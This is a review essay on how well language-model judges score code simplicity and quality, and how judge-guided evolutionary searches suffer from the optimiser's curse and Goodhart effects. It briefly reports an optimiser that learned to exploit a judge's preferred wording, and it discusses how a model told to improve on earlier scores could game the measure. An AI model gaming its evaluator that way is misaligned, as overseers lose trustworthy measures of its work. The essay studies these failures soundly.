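*ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build whole projects, reports a more favourable result. Its judge's scores for qualities such as readability and organisation correlated strongly with the average scores of several human annotators. Whole projects probably differ in quality more than short snippets do, which would make them easier to rank. Candidates in a search are usually much more alike, and Landesberg's judge did worse when choosing among answers to the same prompt. Small human samples can also make judges look better than they are. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that one study compared judges with only two human raters before concluding that judges could replace people on some software tasks.

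### What happens when names and comments change

Correlations don't show which features of the code a judge responds to. Simões and Venson tested this by editing their 12 Java classes. In one version they removed all the explanatory comments, and in another they replaced the names of variables and methods with those of vegetables and spices, such as `potato` and `parsley`. In a third they corrected the faults reported by SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against fixed rules.

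The vegetable names had by far the largest effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score for every class, by between 20% and 78%. Other models' scores changed less, and the small Llama 3.1-8B gave four classes the same score as before. Complaints about poor names in the judges' explanations rose from 4 to 890. SonarQube's results did not change at all. A classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues, trained on human ratings, changed its scores by less than 3% for 10 of the 12 classes. It measures whether different parts of a program share vocabulary, which they still do when the names are vegetables.

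Removing the comments had a smaller effect. It lowered 38 of the 108 average scores, raised nine and left the rest unchanged. Fixing the faults SonarQube found made little consistent difference.

These results show that judges respond to the meaning of names, which the other tools largely missed. They don't show whether the judges' scores changed by the right amount, because Simões and Venson compared the judges with the classifier and SonarQube, and didn't ask programmers whether a class with vegetables for names is 20% or 78% less readable. The edit was also extreme. A search is more likely to produce slightly misleading names, such as `sorted_items` for a partly sorted list, and a judge that relies on names may score the code as if those names were accurate.

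### Tidy code with complicated logic

If a judge gives most weight to names, comments and layout, its grades will be useful only as long as tidy code also tends to be simple. Two studies, neither of which tested a judge, suggest that code written by language models often has one of these qualities without the other.

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models maintain real Python projects over many rounds of changes and compared their successful solutions with the human ones. Fifteen of the models beat the human code more often than they lost to it on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 lost on the maintainability index. The models' patches were also shorter than the human ones, so extra lines can't explain their lower maintainability scores. Chen and colleagues think people use the additional lines for structure that makes later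 changes easier.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared code from five models with human code on 2,735 tasks. On a readability formula fitted to human labels, the two were about equal. The researchers then examined less readable snippets from each group by hand:

| Fault | Human code | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
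| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

Excessive complexity was the most common fault in generated code, but it was nearly as common in human code. The two differ more in visible signs of carelessness. In human programs, inconsistent style and missing comments may be signs that the logic needs work too. Generated programs mostly lack these signs, even when they are complicated. In a system like AlphaEvolve, a language model writes all the new code, so a judge that learned from human code to associate tidiness with quality would probably overrate some of the candidates. This is an inference from the two studies, and an experiment could test it by having people and judges rate the same evolved programs.

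### A code-quality judge in production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that made this kind of mistake. The judge rated directories of source code from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including readability and robustness, and gave an overall score. Most directories held ten to fifty files, and 54 directories served as a test set. The judge's instructions were repeatedly rewritten to bring its scores closer to those of expert reviewers.

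Wahi reports three cases in which code with serious faults scored 4 out of 5:

- A service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. The human expert gave it 1.
- A user-interface component opened event subscriptions and never closed them, so old handlers piled up in memory. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.
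- A utility library contained working passwords for a live system and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive.

In the last case, the judge found and described the relevant code but treated a fault as a strength. GPT-6.1 Sol made a similar error when it listed the problems but barely lowered its score for them, giving 18 out of 20. Very simple code can have a memory leak, so a leak isn't a failure of simplicity. The cases are still relevant to judging simplicity because a tidy appearance raised scores for qualities it is weak evidence of. Wahi describes three cases but doesn't report how often this happened.

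Wahi then tried to correct the judge over six rounds. Each of the 54 directories accounts for 1.9 percentage points, so the table also gives the number of directories on which the judge exactly matched the reference score.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Share | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
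| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Telling the judge what to penalise did not improve its scoring, even when the new rules described faults it had failed to penalise before. The only clear improvement came from having the judge write its rationale before its score, with the rubric unchanged. A language model writes one token at a time, so the rationale can influence the score only if it comes first. A rationale written after the score may simply justify it.

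The gain from 42.6% to 51.9% is relative to the worst round. Compared with the original rubric, the judge matched three more directories. Wahi ran each version once and says that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case. That would make the gain larger than the noise but still small. CoReEval provides slight evidence against asking for the reasoning first. Its simple prompts asked for the score before the reasoning, and the versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning first had a slightly larger average error (0.93 against 0.89). Asking for the reasoning first adds little overhead, but it may not help every judge.

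The reference scores are a bigger problem because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a strong model until it came within 0.3 points of those scores on average, then used it to label the other 39. Most of the test therefore measures how well one model agrees with another. Instructions that matched 80% of the scores on a 15-directory tuning set matched only 51.9% on the full set, which suggests they overfitted the small sample. Wahi's report is one author's account of a private system built on a single family of models, and outsiders can't rerun it. It also describes an optimiser that learned to exploit another judge's preferred wording, which is a separate problem from the errors a judge makes when nothing is optimising against it.

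### Length, position and self-preference

Wahi's review of earlier work lists three well-known biases. Judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and text they wrote themselves. Researchers established these biases mostly by studying how judges rate chatbot answers, and the evidence on simplicity is indirect.

A preference for length would be especially damaging here, because it would reward the opposite of what the engineer asked for. Wang and Barr's results are evidence against a preference for just any extra code. When they inserted unrelated or unreachable code into a class, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score in every Java case and 96% of Python cases. Judges are more likely to reward length when it comes from comments. CoReEval's judges mentioned comments more than any other feature, and in Simões and Venson's test, deleting them lowered scores about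 four times as often as it raised them. Some of those reductions were surely justified, since good comments help readers. But redundant comments are a common fault of generated code, and *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judging the quality of comments as still difficult for language models.

The same study notes position bias, which affects only judges that see several candidates in one prompt. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, reports that verdicts also depend on the model, the task format and the prompt design. An engineer who validates a judge and then rewrites its prompt would need to check the judge again.

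Self-preference may do little harm in a search where one model writes and grades every candidate, because an equal bonus for all of them leaves their order unchanged. The bonus matters when the search compares its candidates with a program that a person wrote, or when several models propose edits and the judge's own model could gain an advantage. The bonus could also vary between candidates. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) distinguishes code that people understand from code that models understand, and warns that code which makes sense to a model may confuse human readers. If a judge grades simplicity by how easily it can follow a program, it might accept code like `days`, whose formula it may well have seen in training.

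## What searches guided by a judge have achieved

A judge that sometimes disagrees with people can still guide a search if it picks the better of two candidates more often than not, because the search selects many times. Researchers have reported large gains from several such systems. Gains in the judge's own score are weaker evidence than gains measured independently, because a search that optimises that score will nearly always raise it.

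### Evolving opinions and short stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) was an early demonstration of search guided by a language-model judge. Its method, QDAIF, is a form of MAP-Elites in which language models write texts, grade them and sort them into bins. The tasks were writing opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician.

In the opinion task, 20 bins run from very negative to very positive. The search starts with texts that a model writes after seeing three hand-written examples. It then repeats four steps, for 2,000 iterations in all:

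1. The search picks a text at random from the bins and puts it in a prompt as one of a few examples. A language model continues the prompt with a new text.
2. A second model, the judge, answers whether the new text is a good piece on the topic. The quality score comes from the probability it gives to "yes" compared with "no", so it is much finer than a plain verdict.
3. The judge answers whether the text is positive or negative, and the probabilities of those two words determine the bin.
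4. The usual MAP-Elites rule, applied to the quality score, decides whether the text enters the bin.

QDAIF beat four simpler methods on the sum of the best quality scores from each bin, but the judge supplied both the scores and the bins. In a more informative blind study, six people, all co-authors of the paper or their colleagues, rated texts from 1 to 5, with two people rating each text. The last column in the table is high only if people found good texts in every category.

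| Method | Mean human rating | Human score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Same three examples in every prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Search for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Same three examples, shuffled | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Random search that discards nothing | 3.30 | 0.606 |

The method in the first row samples repeatedly from one fixed prompt, without building on earlier texts, and the judge then picks the best results. People rated these texts slightly higher than QDAIF's (4.13 versus 3.90), and the two methods were nearly equal in variety. Each average covers only 15 texts, so the difference in ratings amounts to seven points spread over 30 ratings. The random search is a better test of the judge's influence because, like QDAIF, it built on its own earlier texts, but it had no judge to decide which ones to keep. People rated its texts 0.6 points lower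 than QDAIF's.

The judge agreed with an individual annotator on a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Human ratings of quality rose with the judge's score over most of the range, but no longer tracked it between 0.995 and 1, the top of the scale. The researchers suspect that some texts had picked up phrasings that raised the judge's score but did not impress people.

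A second gap, between human ratings and the judge's scores, appeared with larger models as writers. In the story task, human ratings rose from 3.43 with a 13-billion-parameter writer to 4.03 with a 70-billion-parameter one, but the judge gave the largest writer the lowest total score.

The search worked much better with a judge than with an embedding model, which takes less compute and measures how close a text's meaning is to a query. People preferred the texts from the judge-guided run in all four matched pairs of runs, with average ratings of 1.7 to 4.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 for the embedding runs. The embedding runs had converged on texts that closely resembled the query.

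In a later experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, graded them and sorted them by genre and tone. QDAIF's total score was 130, compared with 76 for poems written without any search. But GPT-4 had graded its own work, and the human study did not cover the poems. Asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone also did as well as the best version of the search.

### Turning a request into a checklist

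Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, applied the idea to more practical tasks, such as building software and drawing charts. To make judging easier, one agent in their system, MADE, splits the request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. The judge marks each requirement as met or not, rather than deciding whether the chart is good. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets, so a chart that meets six of eight scores 0.75.

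The judge also criticizes each candidate in writing. In every round, the search copies the best candidates unchanged, takes the top half as parents, and has a "creator" agent revise them in response to the criticism. With a population of four and three rounds, a run produces at most 16 candidates, compared with thousands for AlphaEvolve, so MADE's results provide little evidence of whether a judge remains reliable over a long run.

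| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After | Who graded the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not stated |
| DevAI (software) | Tasks solved | 3.6% | 1.8% | Not stated |
| InfoBench, hard set (detailed instructions) | Texts meeting every constraint | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities) | Mean score, 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge agent |
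| MatPlotBench (charts) | Mean score, 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | The judge agent |

The "before" score for DevAI is that of the best program in the first population, so the gain of 13.4 points comes from the three rounds of evolution. For the other benchmarks, it is the score of a single attempt by a model, which is easy to beat. MADE's instruction-following runs cost nearly five times as much as one attempt, and its chart runs cost about 17 times as much. Zhao and colleagues do not report the result of spending the same money on independent attempts and having the judge pick the best.

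On DevAI, the share of requirements met rose over three rounds, while the number of tasks solved fell from two to one out of 55. That drop could easily be chance, but meeting more requirements clearly did not lead to more finished software. GPT-Pilot, an existing coding agent, met only 39.9% of requirements but solved three tasks. A fitness score that counts requirements gives as much credit for an easy one as for the one that makes the program work.

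Written criticism helped substantially with the charts. When the creator received only the numerical score, the result was 54.3 instead of 59.9, a loss of about two fifths of the gain over a single attempt. Some of the benefit may have come from the judge's greater ability, since Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, as the creator and the stronger GPT-4o as the judge. The judge's comments could have contained ideas that the creator would not have produced, which is useful but different from selection.

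### When the same judge grades the result

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the same judge guided the search and awarded the final scores. A candidate can therefore survive the search because of the judge's mistakes and benefit from the same mistakes in the final grading. A rise from 4.28 to 4.90 might reflect better answers, answers better suited to GPT-4o's preferences, or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

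The chart result is somewhat stronger than the BigGen one because the final grading used information that the search apparently lacked. The same judge guided the search and graded the final charts, but in the final grading it compared each chart with a reference image, whereas the fitness that Zhao and colleagues define uses only the list of requirements.

Zhao and colleagues don't name a grader for DevAI or InfoBench. They describe the list of requirements as predefined in one place and as the work of an agent in another, so its origin is unclear. If the search used the benchmark's own list, it was optimising for the same criteria it was tested on. In MADE's favour, the evolved texts for the hard instructions were slightly shorter than the single attempts, averaging 1,987 characters against 2,025, so padding can't explain the higher pass rate.

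The paper reports no human check on any of the four benchmarks, but it does test whether the judge scores charts consistently. The scores changed little when the researchers raised the judge's randomness or added noise to the images, especially for charts that scored well. The judge is therefore reliable, but its scores may still not measure chart quality accurately.

### Gains that a separate measure confirmed

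In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) avoided the problem by hiding the true score from the search and looking it up only afterwards. Their search rewrote the program that controls how a language model uses tools and responds to failures. The model bought items in WebShop, a simulated store that rewards each purchase according to how well it matches the customer's request.

In each of 40 rounds, GPT-5.5 rewrote the program, the new versions carried out shopping tasks, and a judge read the records. The search kept a new version only if the judge scored it above the current best. The judge's comments on all versions, including rejected ones, went into the next prompt.

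Teng and colleagues compared three sources of scores. In the simplest, GPT-5.5 scored its own programs. In the second, GPT-OSS-120B scored the programs using a fixed rubric. For the third, they evolved the judge's code and prompt on clothing purchases with known rewards, then froze the judge and used it for other goods, such as garden equipment. All three searches started from programs with a mean true reward of about 0.31.

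| Source of the scores | True reward, tasks used in the search | True reward, new tasks | Perfect purchases, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the programs | 0.61 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 0.70 | 37% |
| Judge evolved on known rewards | 0.78 | 0.79 | 51% |

This is the clearest evidence that a judge can guide a program search towards something it can't measure directly. The improvement carried over to new tasks, and searching with the better judge led to better programs. The advantage was smaller when the search began with a program already tuned on clothing. In that case, programs found with the evolved judge scored 0.70 on the search tasks, compared with 0.66 for those found with the fixed rubric, and the share of perfect purchases was almost the same. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

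The evolved judge helped mostly by leading GPT-5.5 to write better programs, more than by selecting better among them. If the fixed-rubric search had always kept the best program it generated, its result would have risen only from 0.697 to 0.705, far below the 0.780 reached with the evolved judge. The judge's written comments probably contributed. In a separate comparison, the evolved judge's search reached 0.70 with comments and 0.66 with scores alone, though Teng and colleagues regard that difference as uncertain.

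Shopping is easier to judge than simplicity because the customer states a product, a colour and a price limit, and the judge can check each one against the purchase. The evolved judge also relied heavily on ordinary code. When Teng and colleagues removed its language-model call, it predicted the reward slightly more accurately. An engineer developing a simplicity judge in the same way would first need programs with reliable simplicity ratings.

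*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) provides a second confirmed case, with a check that took much more computation. One of its searches produced instructions for cleaning the web text used to train language models. The system applied each set of instructions to 500 documents, and a model compared 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals and gave scores from 1 to 10. The search used no computed measure of quality. The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens. The model trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.1 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the one trained on the raw data. Data cleaned with less refined instructions from the same system gave 41.2, so further refinement improved benchmark scores, which the judge had not been given.

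Nearly nine tenths of the gain came from four multiple-choice benchmarks on general knowledge, common sense and medicine, while scores fell on six other benchmarks. The model trained on the raw data scored little better than guessing on those four, so part of the gain may have come from the cleaned text making it easier to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Judges combined with executed tests

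Other systems use a judge alongside a real measurement, which makes large failures less likely but makes it harder to tell how much the judge contributes. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs new versions of linear attention. Linear attention is a form of the mechanism that language models use to relate words to earlier ones, and it needs less computation than the standard form. ASI-Arch trains a small model with each design, then computes a fitness score that gives equal weight to the improvement in training loss, the benchmark results, and a judge's assessment of complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty.

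The formula gives proportionally less credit for large measured gains, so the judge's relative influence grew after about 900 of the 1,773 experiments. The judge's scores rose throughout the run, and loss and benchmark results also kept improving. The researchers retrained five of the best designs as models with 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with DeltaNet, the human design that the search started from. On average, the five scored 0.77 points higher than DeltaNet on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 points higher on six others.

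The unused benchmarks confirm a small improvement in language ability, but that is the property the other two thirds of the fitness already measured. Xu, Liu and colleagues report no run without the judge, so nobody can tell whether it helped. They did measure one of the qualities it was supposed to assess, which is efficiency:

| Design | Training speed, tokens per second | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|
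| DeltaNet | 5,063 | 11.4 |
| Five ASI-Arch finalists | 3,426 to 4,168 | 16.3 to 22.8 |

Every finalist trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42% more memory. The researchers describe this as competitive because the new designs do more computation. The judge's score combined several qualities, so novelty could offset a design's slowness. The *ASI-Evolve* paper, which reports the same architecture search, acknowledges that judge scores penalise computationally demanding designs but cannot guarantee that the designs will be as fast as well-engineered human ones.

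*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to decide which ideas to test. The judge is a small language model trained on 24,445 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and it predicts reviewers' average rating of a paper from the abstract. A second model proposes ideas for solving mathematical problems, and the system turns an idea into a program and runs it only if the judge predicts a rating above 5.5. In a test on 100 later conference papers, the judge correctly predicted whether the rating was above that threshold for 72 of them. Three human researchers averaged 65%, and GPT-5 scored 53%.

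An exact check confirmed the system's best result, a packing of 32 circles into a square with radii adding up to 2.939, compared with 2.937 for AlphaEvolve. The system also beat the best human result on one other of the eight problems, matched it on two and fell short on four.

The gate's contribution is doubtful. In a test on a circle-packing problem, it rejected 151 ideas, and 108 of them failed when the researchers ran them anyway. Yu and colleagues present this as 71.5% accuracy. But only 28.9% of the ideas the gate accepted ran successfully, so about 71% of those failed too. On these figures, the gate was no better than random rejection at spotting ideas that wouldn't run. It may have favoured ideas that led to better programs when they did run, but this comparison doesn't measure that. AlphaResearch converged faster than ShinkaEvolve on three of four problems, though the two systems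 differ in more than the gate.

Yu and colleagues also show that AlphaResearch's ideas score higher than those of a version guided only by program results. The judge that served as the gate also gave these scores, so this is another case of a system scoring well with its own judge.

A search guided by a computed score still needs a separate measure to evaluate its results. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) improved generated code by repeatedly showing a language model the problems found by Pylint, which checks coding conventions, and Bandit, which checks security, and accepting only edits that improved the code. It reports up to 32% less insecure code, with few further improvements after the third or fourth round. Its quality metric is based on the same two tools, and code with fewer Pylint warnings could still be just as hard for a person to read.

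### Has anyone checked judged simplicity during a run?

There may be no published search that rewards simplicity as scored by a judge and also records an independent measure of simplicity at each generation. The closest is *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, which used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair the members of two sets one to one with none left over.

The judge in that search gave zero to programs that cheated, for example by listing both sets and pairing their elements in order. It also checked whether the code did what its description claimed, and it scored simplicity from 0 to 1, with high scores for intuitive programs that revealed why the two sets match and low scores for convoluted ones with many special cases. The final score was a weighted average of the judge's grades and an exact test of how close the program came to a bijection on small examples.

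The search solved one of three problems, finding a known bijection after 60 iterations. The exact test confirmed that the program paired everything correctly on the examples it covered. Nobody measured whether programs became simpler during the run, and there was no run without the simplicity grade for comparison. The researchers had trouble setting the judge's weight. Too little weight left useless programs without a penalty, and too much let high grades given by chance misdirect the search. They concluded that a language model would work better as a filter, for instance to remove cheating programs, than as a source of scores.

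ASI-Arch offers a partial comparison. Its judge considered complexity, and the researchers plotted the candidates' parameter counts over the run. Most stayed in the lower ranges, so the designs did not generally grow as judge scores rose. But parameter count is a poor measure of how complicated a design is. The finalists added several processing paths to DeltaNet, with components to choose between them, and nobody asked people whether the designs were simple or elegant.

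The missing measurement would take little work. An engineer could calculate Halstead effort, as in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, but record it next to the judge's grade instead of optimising it. Because the formula ignores the meaning of names, a few programmers would also need to rate a sample of routines from the start, middle and end of the run, without knowing which stage each came from.

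## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score

Suppose the engineer's judge overrates sorting routines as often as it underrates them, and by the same amount. The grade of a randomly picked routine is then correct on average, but the top-scoring routine's grade is too high on average, because a routine is more likely to come top if the judge has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who always choose the option with the best estimate should expect some disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased.

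Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options with a true value of zero, and estimates that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart. According to their 2007 correction, which replaced figures that were much too low, it averages 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.21 when they differ by 2. Evolutionary search tends to be near the high end of this range, because many candidates are slight edits of the same parent and differ little in quality.

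### How much of a winning score is error

Let a candidate's score *S* be its true quality *Q* plus the judge's error *E*. Suppose *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. They then contribute to the score in the same way, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error.

When the variances differ, the best prediction of *Q* from *S* is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of *Q* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. The covariance is simply var(*Q*), because *E* is unrelated to *Q*, and the variance of *S* is var(*Q*) + var(*E*). Therefore:

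expected quality = *S* × var(*Q*) / (var(*Q*) + var(*E*))

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and both variances are 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.58. Its expected quality is half that, 2.29.

The judge's errors make the winner look 2.29 points better than it is. They also lead the search to a worse winner, since a perfect judge would have found a candidate with a quality of 3.24. In this model, the winner's expected quality is 3.24 times the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 in the example. With a correlation of 0.27, the figure for Landesberg's judge among answers to the same prompt, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have an expected quality of only 0.87.

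The formula has done fairly well in a test on real searches. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and compared each winner's lead over its group's average on a small set of questions with its lead on other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the lead on other questions was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions of this ratio were off by 0.064 on average across all the set sizes tested. They were too high where a few rewrites were disastrous, because the formula assumes a normal distribution, in which such extremes are very rare.

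### What repeated grading can and can't remove

If the judge grades every candidate four times with independent errors, averaging the grades divides the error variance by four. The winning score then falls to 3.62, while the winning program's expected quality rises to 2.90.

But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for reassuring comments. Suppose half of the error variance comes from preferences like this, which every grading shares:

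| How the judge grades 1,000 candidates | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Four times, errors independent | 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| Four times, half the variance shared | 0.625 | 4.13 | 2.54 |
| Any number of times, half the variance shared | at least 0.5 | at least 3.97 | at most 2.65 |
| Without error | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

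Averaging more gradings does not remove the errors they share. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that if one grading has error variance σ² and the errors of any two gradings have correlation ρ, the average of *k* gradings has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*). This variance never falls below ρσ², however large *k* becomes. When ρ is above 1/4, even unlimited gradings therefore reduce the variance less than four independent gradings would.

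Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias, but a preference for long answers has the same effect in both orders and survives.

Adding judges reduces bias only to the extent that their preferences differ. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, although their random errors still shrink to 0.29 of a single judge's. Their average score therefore has much less random error than a single judge's score but almost as much bias. In another calculation, judges rank 20 equally good models. One judge overstates the winner's quality by 2.09 units, while ten judges overstate it by 0.66 if their preferences are unrelated and by 1.07 if the correlation is 0.9. These results follow from assumed values, and nobody has yet estimated the bias terms in Arbuzov's model from a real panel.

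### Lucky scores that stay in the database

Most searches grade a candidate once and store the result, so a program that gets a lucky grade keeps it. Under a replacement rule like OpenEvolve's, every challenger then has to beat that inflated grade, and a better program can fail to do so.

Suppose the judge's grades run from 0 to 1 and have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A routine with a true simplicity of 0.80 received a grade of 0.95. To replace it, a child with a true simplicity of 0.85 needs a grade above 0.95, which it would get about 16% of the time. If the search graded both programs again, the child would win about 64% of the time. Until another program replaces it, the overrated routine also serves as a parent, and its inflated score appears in the prompts for later edits.

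Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. Their loops kept one instruction at a time and reused the same questions in every generation. With 16 questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting customers' banking queries, scores in the 16-question loops rose by an average of 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction's.

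It is less clear whether lock-in makes the final result worse. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the models' rewrites improved on the current instruction, so an inflated score also kept out many harmful changes. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new questions every generation, which did not raise the final gain. Using more questions raised the real gain on a question-classification task from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, but had no clear benefit on school mathematics.

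Searches that keep many candidates have the same problem. Hu and Tang also measured GEPA, which evolves a population of prompts. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2; on banking queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

### Evolved scaffolds and small validation sets

A scaffold is a program that organises a series of language-model calls to solve a task, for example by asking for several answers and comparing them. Testing one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10, so searches tend to use only about 100 questions, including repeats. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined how closely the selected scaffolds' performance matches their scores.

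Gideoni and colleagues compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a much simpler search that requests 50 scaffolds independently and keeps the best. They also included scaffolds that didn't come from a search, which ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer. GPT-4.1-nano answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches selected scaffolds on the 2024 questions, asking each question three times. The team then retested the scaffolds with ten repetitions on both the 2024 and 2025 questions.

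| Scaffold | 2024, original score | 2024, tested again | 2025, ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 5 | 28.9% | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Majority vote of 10 | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.7% |
| Best from ADAS | 26.7% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Best from ShinkaEvolve | 34.4% | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| Best of 50 independent attempts | 35.6% | 26.7% | 24.7% |

Every scaffold that a search had selected scored lower the second time, by up to 8.9 points. The two majority votes improved by about 5 points. Nobody had picked them for their original scores, so those scores were as likely to be unlucky as lucky. ShinkaEvolve and the independent attempts originally scored higher than both majority votes, but they scored lower than both on the repeated 2024 test.

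All the scaffolds scored lower on the 2025 questions, which were probably harder. The majority votes dropped 8 to 9 points from 2024 to 2025 and the selected scaffolds dropped 2.0 to 9.3, so the selected scaffolds don't seem to have been unusually well suited to the 2024 questions. Their inflated scores came mostly from chance in individual runs, which repeated testing can reveal.

Gideoni and colleagues then gave promising scaffolds a second, larger test during the search. With this change, the independent attempts produced a scaffold that scored 29.0% on the 2025 questions, 4.3 points higher than before and about the same as a majority vote of ten.

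*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found a similar effect in evolved pipelines of small models that write code. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one, and the pipeline that scored best in repeated tests did not come from the run with the highest score during the search. Each generation used only 25 problems, so one lucky solution raised a score by 4 percentage points.

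All these experiments used fixed rules to grade answers, and the errors came from too few questions or from chance in the models' answers. Language-model judges add other errors, some of which more testing with the same judge would not reveal.

### When more selection makes the winner worse

In the normal model, a larger search widens the gap between the winner's score and its expected quality, but it still raises both. Increasing the search from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the score from 4.58 to 5.45 and the expected quality from 2.29 to 2.72. The optimiser's curse is therefore not a reason to search less. If quality falls as the score rises, there must be some other cause.

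Rare, very large errors are one such cause. Suppose the judge also gives one candidate in 10,000 an extra 20 points, regardless of its quality. Any candidate that gets this bonus beats every candidate that doesn't. In a search of 1,000 candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one gets it, and the winner's expected quality is about 2.1. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and the winner's expected quality falls to about 1.1.

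In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long tails make the strong form more likely. Measuring the average error on a few hundred ordinary programs would be a poor way to estimate the tail, because a flaw that affects one program in 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample.

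Errors can also change as the search proceeds. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal:

- Regressional: selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to be positive. This is the optimiser's curse, and it affects every imperfect measure.
- Extremal: selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Shorter routines may be easier to read among ordinary programs, but a search that keeps rewarding brevity will eventually produce one-line puzzles.
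- Causal: the optimiser changes something that accompanied quality without causing it. Programmers who write clear comments may also write clear logic, but adding comments to a tangled routine leaves it tangled.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goal responds to the measure. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

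The extremal form of Goodhart's law is more likely in an evolutionary search than in a single choice from a fixed set. Picking the best of 1,000 sorting routines returns one of those 1,000. An evolutionary search builds each generation from the winners of the last, so its programs can become very different from those on which the engineer first tested the judge.

The causal form of Goodhart's law applies because the editing model changes programs as well as selecting among them. The adversarial form, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as involving an agent that responds to incentives, is harder to apply. Random variation doesn't fit that description because it has no goal, but a language model that is given earlier scores and told to improve on them comes closer.

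### The rise and fall of true quality

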